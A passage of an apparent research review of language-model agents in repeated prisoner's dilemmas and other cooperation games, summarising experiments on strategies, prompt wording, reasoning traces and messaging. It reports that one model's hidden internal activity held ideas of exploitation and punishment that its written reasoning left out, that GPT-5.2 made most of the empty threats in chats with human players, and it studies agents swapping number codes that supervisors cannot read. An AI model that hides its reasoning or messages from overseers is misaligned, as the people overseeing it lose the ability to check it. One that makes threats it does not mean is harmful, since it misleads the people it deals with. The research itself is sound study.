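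Rankings also depend on the tournament's rules, such as whether models play copies of themselves. When all the models were instructed to outscore the other agent, Llama came first with 6.88 points and the other four had about 5.12 each. Three of Llama's points came from cooperating with its own copy, and without those games it would have come last. As in Axelrod's tournaments, the ranking mostly reflects which agents were entered.

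### Showing the models one more round

To check whether earlier rounds also matter, Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds to each model, which takes 21 separate questions.

Claude's answers changed a good deal when it saw two rounds of history instead of one. With one round, it always cooperated after exploiting its partner. With two, it still cooperated if the partner had exploited it in the earlier round, as though the two defections cancelled out, but never if both had cooperated in that round. But Claude also defected after a round of mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before that, which a Forgiver player would not do.

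Llama became more lenient. It cooperated 76% of the time after being exploited once following mutual cooperation, but never after being exploited twice in a row. This resembles tit-for-two-tats. Llama's strategy was no longer an equilibrium, and neither was Gemini's. The strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were still partner strategies.

Claude plays Forgiver when the prompt shows one round, but an agent with a long record of its partner's moves might use a different strategy.

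### Changing the units and the language

In theory, the units of the payoffs don't matter. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies both T − R and T − P by ten, so thresholds such as (T − R)/(T − P) don't change. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scaling the payoffs affects how language models play.

The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20. Each model played against copies of itself in games of exactly ten rounds, with 10,000 games in all. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and gave the payoffs as penalties to minimise. The penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

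Every model's cooperation rate changed with the factor. Grok's ranged from 27% to 91%, GPT's from 44% to 68% and Gemini's from 68% to 87%, while Qwen's and Claude's each varied by less than ten percentage points. Most of the large changes occurred at small payoffs. The models' rates often moved in opposite directions, so the five-model average varied less than the rates for Grok, GPT and Gemini.

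The language of the prompt also affected cooperation, though the language in which models cooperated most varied by model. Four of the five models reacted most to the change of units in English. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts told the models to maximise a reward even though the numbers were penalties, so differences between languages may come from the wording.

Han and colleagues also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini behaved as labelled, the label made no clear difference to GPT, and Qwen and Grok still did the opposite, Qwen by 68 percentage points. The story could partly explain why models did the opposite of their label, since a "cooperative" suspect usually helps the interrogators. But it would not explain why Claude and Gemini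 changed direction when the penalties became fractions.

### Following the partner or oneself

A cooperation rate doesn't show what a model is responding to, so Han and colleagues split its behaviour into three parts. Let p_CD be the chance that a player cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, and define p_CC, p_DC and p_DD in the same way, with the player's own move first. Then

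reciprocity = ½(p_CC + p_DC − p_CD − p_DD),

persistence = ½(p_CC + p_CD − p_DC − p_DD),

matching = ½(p_CC + p_DD − p_CD − p_DC).

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move, and for a reactive strategy it equals r = p − q. Persistence is the effect of the player's own last move. Matching is the extra tendency to cooperate when both players made the same last move. The table shows all three measures for two textbook strategies and for the answers that Pal and colleagues collected with one round of history.

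| Strategy | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.16 |

Persistence does not exceed reciprocity in any of these five models. In the games of Han and colleagues, persistence exceeded reciprocity in all five of their models, narrowly in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by much more in the others. Reciprocity was positive in four of their models and negative in Qwen. Their results suggest that models mostly repeat their own moves and respond less to their partners' moves.

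Part of that persistence may be an artefact of pooling agents with different personas, because some models behaved very differently depending on the persona. If one agent always cooperates and another always defects, neither responds to its own last move. But in the pooled data, cooperation always follows cooperation and defection always follows defection, which gives a persistence of 1. Separate estimates for each persona would show how much of the effect remains.

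Ten rounds of play are also too few to identify a strategy, especially if both players cooperate throughout. When none of four textbook strategies fitted a game exactly, Han and colleagues used a small neural network to find the closest one. About 95% of the games labelled tit-for-tat with the network's help had no exact match, so those labels indicate only a loose resemblance. Direct questions avoid this difficulty, but they ask about situations that the model may never get into.

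### Inside one model's reasoning

Neither method shows how a model arrives at its move. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies this in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that was trained to reason like the larger DeepSeek-R1 and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The model played 250 games of 30 rounds at the standard payoffs, 50 against each of five fixed opponents. The researchers showed it the last ten rounds and told it there was a 70% chance of another round, but did not describe the opponent. They then split its reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they asked the model which of the five opponents it was facing and which move it would make, and recorded the probability of each answer.

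The table compares the results before the first sentence and after the last. The best move is to cooperate with an opponent playing tit-for-tat, or with one playing grim trigger as long as nobody has defected. In all other cases, the best move is to defect.

| Opponent | Correct identification, before | Correct identification, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
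|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always-defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model usually reviewed the history, then formed and checked a guess about the opponent, and then worked out the expected points. Its guess typically stopped changing 40% of the way through the text for an always-cooperate opponent, and only after 88% for tit-for-tat. Its choice of move did not settle until the very end. Changes in the guess predicted later changes in the move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in the guess.

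The model correctly identified the random opponent only a quarter of the time but still usually made the best move, because it tends to defect when uncertain. This tendency lowers its score against tit-for-tat, where the reasoning made its play worse.

A tit-for-tat opponent copies the model's defections, so after several rounds of mutual defection, the visible history misleadingly shows an opponent that always defects. The evidence for tit-for-tat is in earlier rounds, which drop out of the ten-round window. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, and the probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

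The model could have tested its guess that the opponent always defects by cooperating. With a 70% chance of another round, a return to lasting cooperation with a tit-for-tat opponent is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, against 3.33 for continued mutual defection. If the guess is right, the model loses only 1.7 points over the two rounds of cooperation needed for the test.

In 94.6% of the rounds where the model misidentified a tit-for-tat opponent, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning. In the tenth round of one game, its reasoning treated tit-for-tat as almost certain for about 17 sentences, then returned to an old defection and ruled out tit-for-tat within eight more sentences.

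The 94.6% figure probably overstates the model's ability to identify the right option. Its guesses varied widely, and a model choosing among five options over dozens of sentences is likely to guess the right one at some point. Still, the model expressed doubt less often in later rounds, whether or not its guess was right, so it was increasingly unlikely to reconsider an early mistake.

The written reasoning also omitted some concepts found in the model's internal activity. When the researchers translated that activity into the words the model was closest to producing, terms for exploitation and punishment often appeared. In about 70% of rounds, words for punishment appeared in this readout but not in the written reasoning. In one game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the readout about 600 tokens (short pieces of text) before the model wrote it. Anticipating exploitation might push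 the model towards defection, but the researchers did not test whether removing these concepts changed its moves.

### Longer answers and newer models

Pal and colleagues asked each model for a single letter with no explanation. GPT-5 ran at its highest reasoning setting, so it could work through the problem before answering, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could not. GPT-5 was the only model to defect in a known last round. Reasoning may have helped it notice the chance to defect, but GPT-5 differs from the other models in too many ways to be sure.

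Prompts still differ in whether they let the model reason before it moves. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) requires exactly one character per move over 100 rounds, while the prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) allows up to 500 words of reasoning first. A controlled test would give the same model the same questions in both formats.

The five models Pal and colleagues studied also date from 2024 and 2025. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports how often some newer models cooperated after their partner cooperated and after it defected. The models played several cooperation games, most of which lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the length.

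| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso describes the Claude models as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini models as grudge-holders close to grim trigger. These two strategies differ only in the move after a player defects while its partner cooperates, so the rates can't distinguish them without including the player's own last move. The difference between 4.5% and 2.8% after a defection is also weak evidence for two types, especially because the newest models played each fixed opponent only once per game.

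The models differ more clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, cooperated to the end in the games of Pal and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Some of its opponents were programs that defect, so some of its defections in the other 43% were probably retaliation.

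Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. Pal and colleagues found that it always cooperated after mutual cooperation and nearly always after exploiting a partner, while in Affonso's games it cooperated after only 14.3% of its partners' cooperative moves. The known length of the games can't fully explain the difference, because Llama also cooperated throughout Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. Affonso also let the models explain their choices, labeled the moves differently and sampled answers more randomly, and Affonso's rates include games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

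## How language-model agents play one another and fixed opponents

Direct questions show how a model responds to each outcome of a round, but not how often those outcomes will occur in play. A model that answers defection with defection may cooperate in every round with one partner and almost never with another. Cooperation also depends heavily on whether another round will follow.

### The same games with and without repetition

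For CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues gave the same agents the same games with and without repetition. The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which had to answer without reasoning first. Every combination of agents, including copies of the same one, played each of four games three times:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.
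- **Public goods game.** Each of three players either keeps a point or puts it into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2.
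- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to put another $4 into a partner's business, which quadruples all investments. The partner decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns equally.

In the repeated version, the researchers told agents that δ was 0.8 and that partners would see their moves and might be influenced by them. Matches ran for 15 rounds, and the researchers gave later rounds less weight to reflect δ.

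The table rescales average points so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last two columns show mediators and contracts for comparison. A mediator moves on behalf of the agents that delegate their choice to it, and a contract imposes payments that depend on the moves. In theory, either can sustain full cooperation in a single round.

| | One round | Repeated, same partners | Changing partners, short record | Changing partners, long record | Mediator | Contract |
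|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these scores equal the share of cooperative moves. The agents therefore cooperated 10% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas and 77% of the time in repeated ones. Most of the single-round cooperation came from GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, while the newer models nearly always defected.

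Repetition did about as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and better in the trust game, but much worse in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. The incentives don't explain this. With grim trigger, players can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/4 in the traveller's dilemma, 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 5/8 in the trust game. So cooperation should have been easiest to sustain in the traveller's dilemma, where the agents did badly, and hardest in the trust game, where they did best.

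The opening moves are a more likely explanation. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 often defected in the first round even though they knew the game would probably continue. Partners who reciprocate then defect too. Cooperation is also harder in the public goods game because a player can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which hurts the third player as well. The trust game is simpler in that only the partner is tempted to defect. If the partner shares, the investor earns $10 by investing and $6 by holding back.

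Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents cooperated 86% of the time at δ = 0.7, 77% at 0.8 and 84% at 0.9. All three values are well above the threshold of 1/2, so a rational player who expects grim trigger has no reason to behave differently across them. Agents cooperated 85% of the time when shown either two or four rounds of history instead of three. The main experiment's 77% was the lowest of the five results, so it may slightly understate how much these agents usually cooperate.

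### When better-scoring models spread

Users may switch to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each agent and repeatedly increasing the shares of those that scored above average. After 1,000 steps, the average score in the repeated games had risen from 0.59 to 0.99. In single-round games, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the other agents exploited GPT-4o until it disappeared from the population.

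Only the mix of models changes in this simulation; the models themselves do not learn. In the repeated public goods game, Claude and the two Gemini agents earned almost the full 1.5 points against the final population, while the other three earned between 1.24 and 1.31. At the start, only one in eight randomly formed groups of three would consist entirely of Claude and Gemini agents. As these agents spread, they met one another more often and could keep contributing.

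Small groups of reciprocators spread in much the same way in the evolutionary simulations described earlier. But no new agents entered the population here, so the 0.99 is not evidence that the survivors could resist a model designed to exploit them.

### Why a good record earned so little

When partners changed every round, agents saw a record of their current partner's recent games, which made this a test of indirect reciprocity. The longer version of the record also covered that partner's earlier partners and those partners' own partners.

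The agents punished bad records much more reliably than they rewarded good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that agents gave for their moves. With changing partners, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, and none cited reciprocity. In the repeated games, some explanations cited reciprocity, mostly those from Claude and the reasoning version of Gemini. The longer record also lowered the score. Tewolde suggests that the extra information may have been clutter, and cautions that the agents had no way to agree on how to interpret a record. A system that labelled each agent "good" or "bad" might do better.

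### Thirteen fixed opponents

When two models adapt to each other, it is hard to tell which of them caused an outcome. Testing every model against the same fixed programs avoids this problem. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers against 13 such programs in the prisoner's dilemma.

Seven of the programs were always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift, a random player and a generous tit-for-tat that forgave 10% of defections. Suspicious tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat both defect first, then respectively copy or do the opposite of their partner's last move. "Mirror" and "anti-mirror" also respectively copy or reverse the last move. "Gradual" punishes for longer each time, and "soft majority" cooperates if its partner has cooperated more than half the time.

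A strategy that does well against one of these programs can do very badly against another. The table shows how many points four textbook strategies would earn over ten rounds at the standard payoffs.

| Player's strategy | Against generous tit-for-tat | Against suspicious tit-for-tat | Against reverse tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 25 | 19 |
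| Grim trigger | 30 | 13 | 41 |
| Always-defect | 17.6 | 10 | 46 |

Suspicious tit-for-tat is an especially useful opponent for telling strategies apart. In the second round, it cooperates while tit-for-tat and grim trigger players both defect. In the third round, the tit-for-tat player cooperates again, but the grim trigger player keeps defecting.

The larger Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, always cooperated with the program that always cooperates and cooperated much less often with the one that always defects. Across all opponents, they cooperated in every first round and in 67% to 71% of second rounds. This is close to what a tit-for-tat player would do, because three of the 13 programs open with a defection and a fourth, which plays randomly, does so half the time. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cooperated with any opponent.

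Across ten games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of cooperation, and that OpenAI's models have become less cooperative while Google's have become more so. OpenAI's decline comes from its small models, which fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Google's models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, but then dropped to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Size and version seem to matter about as much as the developer.

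The models also faced different mixes of opponents. Nine of the strongest played only fixed programs, with one game per opponent, while the other 16 also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of rounds, compared with 50% for partners of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Judging by how Haiku responded to each kind of move, it would have cooperated in 51% of rounds after the first, rather than 37%, if its partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did. That would have narrowed the gap between the two models' cooperation rates from 32 percentage points to 17. But Opus's own cooperation probably led its partners to cooperate more, because many of the fixed programs reciprocate.

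When the 16 models played one another, most cooperated at least as much with their own copies as with other models. An experiment that uses only copies can therefore overstate how much a model cooperates with other models.

### Models that write a strategy in advance

A language model can also write a complete strategy before the game, which a program then carries out. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models.

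Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, then turned them into code. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. The table shows how often they cooperated in matches without errors.

| Author of the strategies | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Cooperative against cooperative |
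|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3% | 62.9% | 63.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 100.0% |

The two middle columns differ by 0.1 percentage points in every row, or one round in a thousand. Tit-for-tat would produce this pattern, because it loses at most one round to its opponent and otherwise matches it. The strategies that the models wrote as "cooperative" were therefore highly conditional, and aggressive opponents gained almost nothing from them.

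Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. In each match, an agent used a strategy chosen at random from those with its attitude. Agents with higher scores were more likely to produce copies, which replaced other agents until the whole population shared one attitude. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the aggressive attitude took over, and includes the earlier results from Willis and colleagues. In the columns with errors, each move had a 10% chance of error.

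| Author of the strategies | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Eight of 12 start aggressive | Eight of 12 start aggressive, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If scores had no effect | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |

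Without errors, aggressive strategies usually lost, even when they started as a large majority. Errors removed much of the advantage of cooperating, as they do for tit-for-tat, and the newer models did not clearly handle errors better. With errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over more often than its predecessor's did from both starting points.

The prompt also affected the outcome. When it described the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 77% of the runs with errors and an aggressive majority. This was above the 67% expected if scores had no effect, so selection favoured aggression.

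In another version, each model criticised and rewrote its strategies. The aggressive strategies' scores then moved closer to those of the cooperative ones, which Zúñiga Bolívar interprets as greater skill at aggression. Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies seem instead to have become less aggressive. Its rewritten aggressive strategies and their cooperative opponents averaged 2.8 points a round. Players who took turns exploiting each other would average only 2.5, so at least 59% of those rounds must have ended in mutual cooperation.

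Willis and colleagues have since scaled their method up to hundreds of agents that learn from one another. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, they found that newer models made outcomes worse. The larger populations or the different way strategies spread might explain this.

### The same game presented differently

Small changes in the format of a persona can greatly affect how often agents cooperate. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave agents the same persona in a plain, descriptive or tabular format. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with the plain version and 23% with the descriptive one.

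The researchers also described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and presented the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The table shows the largest difference, in percentage points, that each kind of change made to cooperation between two copies of the same model. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
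|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

Switching from the plain to the descriptive persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average against four fixed opponents. For Claude and Gemini too, the effect was larger when copies of the same model played each other than when they played the fixed opponents, but for DeepSeek it was smaller.

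Reciprocity can produce this kind of growth. Suppose a player always cooperates after its opponent cooperates and cooperates 20% of the time after its opponent defects, so its degree of reciprocity, r, is 0.8. A change of wording then makes it 10 percentage points less likely to cooperate in either case. Against an unresponsive opponent, its cooperation rate falls by 10 points. If two copies play a long game, their cooperation rate falls from 100% to 50%, because each responds to the other's decline. The formula x = q/(1 − r) gives this result as 0.1/0.2, where q is the probability of cooperating after a defection.

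When two copies of a model play each other, the more reciprocal the model is, the more a trivial detail of the prompt can affect its measured cooperation. Testing the model against fixed opponents that don't respond to its moves would reduce this weakness, and so would repeating each experiment with several wordings of the prompt.

### Why some studies find defection and others cooperation

The results differ enough to support both the claim that language models defect and the claim that they cooperate. The table compares the conditions in three of the studies. The figures for Affonso cover ten games, and the rest are for the prisoner's dilemma.

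| Experiment | Goal in the prompt | Number of rounds | Reasoning before a move | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues, single | Maximise own points | One | Yes, except one agent | 10% |
| Tewolde and colleagues, repeated | Maximise own points | 80% chance of another | Yes, except one agent | 77% |
| Pal and colleagues, models against each other | Final reward is the sum of all points | At least ten | Only GPT-5 | 100% |
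| Affonso | None in the example prompt | Exactly ten | Allowed | 1.5% to 71.5%, depending on the model |

Differences in the number of rounds explain most of the disagreement between studies over whether language-model agents cooperate. In CoopEval, cooperation rose from 10% in a single-round game to 77% when the game could continue, with the same agents, payoffs and stated goal. Claims that recent models defect are usually based on single-round games.

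Knowing which round is the last affects some models much more than others, as the contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 showed. In Affonso's games, GPT-4.1 cooperated in 47% of ninth rounds and 1.5% of tenth rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in 32% of tenth rounds.

The effect of instructions is less clear. Pal and colleagues tested five models, and three became defectors when told to maximise their own points. CoopEval's agents received almost the same instruction but mostly cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One possible reason is that CoopEval's prompt also stated that partners would see the agent's moves and might respond to them, which gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. Rerunning the experiment without that statement would show how much it matters.

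Reasoning doesn't seem to make much difference, at least for newer models. In CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.77 points a round both with and without reasoning. In Affonso's comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% of the time with its thinking mode on and 40% with it off, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27% of the time with it on and 29% with it off. Affonso's comparison is a weaker test because the models could write out some reasoning even with the mode off.

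Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier research that found that models built for reasoning cooperated less. In CoopEval's single rounds, however, Qwen3 and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text containing step-by-step reasoning, which would reduce the difference between the two kinds of model.

Older and newer models differ mainly in single rounds, where GPT-4o often cooperated and its successors don't. They behave more alike in repeated games. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, much like the newer models that Affonso compares to grim trigger. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) reported in *Nicer than humans* that some older models cooperated more than people typically do. Affonso estimates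 that the larger Claude models still do, while GPT-5 Nano cooperates far less than people.

Studies are less consistent about which developers' models cooperate more. Payne and Alloui-Cros, who ran evolutionary tournaments and collected 32,000 written explanations from the models, found Google's models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar's results agree, with GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four newer models. But Affonso places Anthropic's larger models well ahead of OpenAI's, and in CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma all six agents earned between 1.70 and 1.82 points a round. A company choosing an agent for a long relationship with a supplier would learn more by testing it on the intended task, with several wordings and partners, than by relying on these rankings. All the models in these studies were released by October 2026, and earlier versions differed enough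 from one another that the company would need to repeat the test after each upgrade.

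## Messages and signals in repeated games with AI agents

In most of the language-model experiments described so far, agents could communicate only by cooperating or defecting. Agents that do business with each other can usually send messages too, so they can promise, threaten, explain and lie.

### What a free message can do

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it has no direct effect on payoffs and commits the sender to nothing. Such a message should make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Every player earns more if the partner cooperates, so a player who intends to defect will promise cooperation just as readily as one who intends to cooperate.

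In a repeated game, A may promise to cooperate, and B may believe the promise and play grim trigger. At the standard payoffs, A then does best by keeping the promise when δ is above 1/2 and by breaking it when δ is lower. The promise doesn't change that threshold, so it can't make cooperation the better choice for a player who gains more by defecting.

A free message can still settle which equilibrium the players end up in. Suppose a player has to choose between grim trigger and always-defect, and believes that the partner uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger earns 15 points against itself and 4 against a defector, while always-defect earns 9 and 5. Grim trigger is the better choice if

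15p + 4(1 − p) ≥ 9p + 5(1 − p),

or p ≥ 1/7. A player who puts the chance at 10% should defect, and one who puts it at 20% should cooperate. A few words that move the player from one belief to the other change the whole game.

Those words help only if the partner has reason to believe them, and a cheat can write them too. A costly signal gives the partner a reason, because a cheat would lose more by faking it than the cheat would gain. Suppose A intends to stay and C intends to leave after the first round. Winning B's cooperation is worth 15 − 5 = 10 points to A but only 5 − 1 = 4 points to C. If B cooperates only with partners who first give up 6 points, A will do so and C won't. A large unilateral concession can separate the two kinds of player in the same way.

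### One conversation with an AI partner

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people at two British university laboratories played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew their partner was an AI. Each person played seven games with δ = 0.8, and the AI kept no memory between games. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 37, 30, 17 and 0. With these values, grim trigger beats always-defect if the chance of meeting another grim-trigger player is at least 27%.

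| Partner and chat | People | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 58% | 49% |
| AI, chat before the first round of each game | 72 | 92% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 89% | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 83% | 76% |

The percentages count only the human participants' moves. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of games in every group, so the increase in first-round cooperation came from the participants. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the participant defected first in nearly all of those.

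People who couldn't chat gradually learned to cooperate. Both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. With a single chat before each game, the figure was 79% in the first three. Chatting seems to have sped up learning, but that may not explain the whole difference. Many people without chat still defected after seeing the AI open with cooperation game after game, when they should have had little left to learn about its first move. Those who chatted may also have felt bound by what they had agreed.

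The comparison is flawed because the two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster and the other two played in Birmingham. The change of laboratory probably can't explain a gap of 35 percentage points, but it might explain part of the 8-point gap between AI and human partners. Pairs of people also had only 40 seconds to chat before each round, while people facing the AI had 120. In the last three games, the gap between AI and human partners was 3 points and no longer close to significant.

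Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point to the effect of a single chat. It added 11 points in an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people with the same payoffs played each other. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that the AI was so predictable that there was nothing for later chats to repair. But players in the earlier experiment also saw one move in ten misreported, which gave them misunderstandings to clear up, so either difference could explain the result.

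The researchers then estimated which of six strategies best matched people's moves. Among those who chatted before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, at 40%, but did not appear against the AI. Always-cooperate was the most common against the AI, also at 40%, compared with 15% against a person.

The strategy labels are also uncertain, because always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only after someone defects. Only 16% of rounds with the AI and 29% of rounds with a person came after a defection. Grim trigger was the best match, at 56%, among people who chatted with the AI just once per game, although they cooperated just as often. It is too early to conclude that people forgive machines more readily than they forgive each other.

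Anwar and Georgalos also report that, in chats with the AI, players who had said they would return cooperation did so at least 94% of the time, while players who had threatened to punish defection did so in only half of the 108 cases where the partner defected. But these figures combine people's messages with the AI's. When chat was available before every round, people wrote only about 14 of some 560 threats, so almost all the empty threats came from GPT-5.2.

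Pairs of people cooperated 76% of the time, even though they rarely threatened or explained anything. Their typical contribution to a chat was two words long, and only 3% of contributions stated a rule for later rounds. Messages can be very short when players only need to indicate which of two equilibria to play.

### Agents that may send only numbers

Agents might coordinate through messages that a human supervisor can't read. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with pairs of GPT-4o agents. Before each move, the agents could write in English, send ten numbers of up to three digits, or send nothing. Two control conditions used meaningless numbers, which came either from agents asked for a random sequence or from a random-number generator. The prompt described each agent as either cooperative or selfish.

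A larger paper with the same main title, *When Numbers Start Talking* (October 2026), added Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, for a total of 26,880 games. Both papers cover the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which the players' interests conflict less or not at all.

The agents mostly sent payoffs. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs were penalties, 82% of the decimal numbers that GPT-4o sent were either 1, the penalty for mutual cooperation, or 0, the penalty for defecting against a cooperator. Some messages were more inventive, such as the first ten Fibonacci numbers, which one cooperative agent sent. Its selfish partner continued the sequence and then defected.

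Receivers did respond to the numbers. Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's move depended on the most frequent number in the message it received. In single rounds, the link was significant in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game, pairing and number format, when about three would be expected by chance. Numbers from the random generator produced no significant link in any of 53 combinations. But agents also responded to numbers that their partners had produced without being told to communicate (23 of 57), so a response doesn't show that the two agents shared a code.

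The numbers also had no consistent effect on cooperation. The table gives three results from the prisoner's dilemma. The first two rows average over every kind of number, including the random ones, and the third covers only decimal numbers that agents sent as messages.

| Model and pair | Round | Cooperation with English | Cooperation with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one cooperative and one selfish | Last of ten | 53% | 19% |
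| DeepSeek-V3, two selfish | Last of ten | 18% | 96% |
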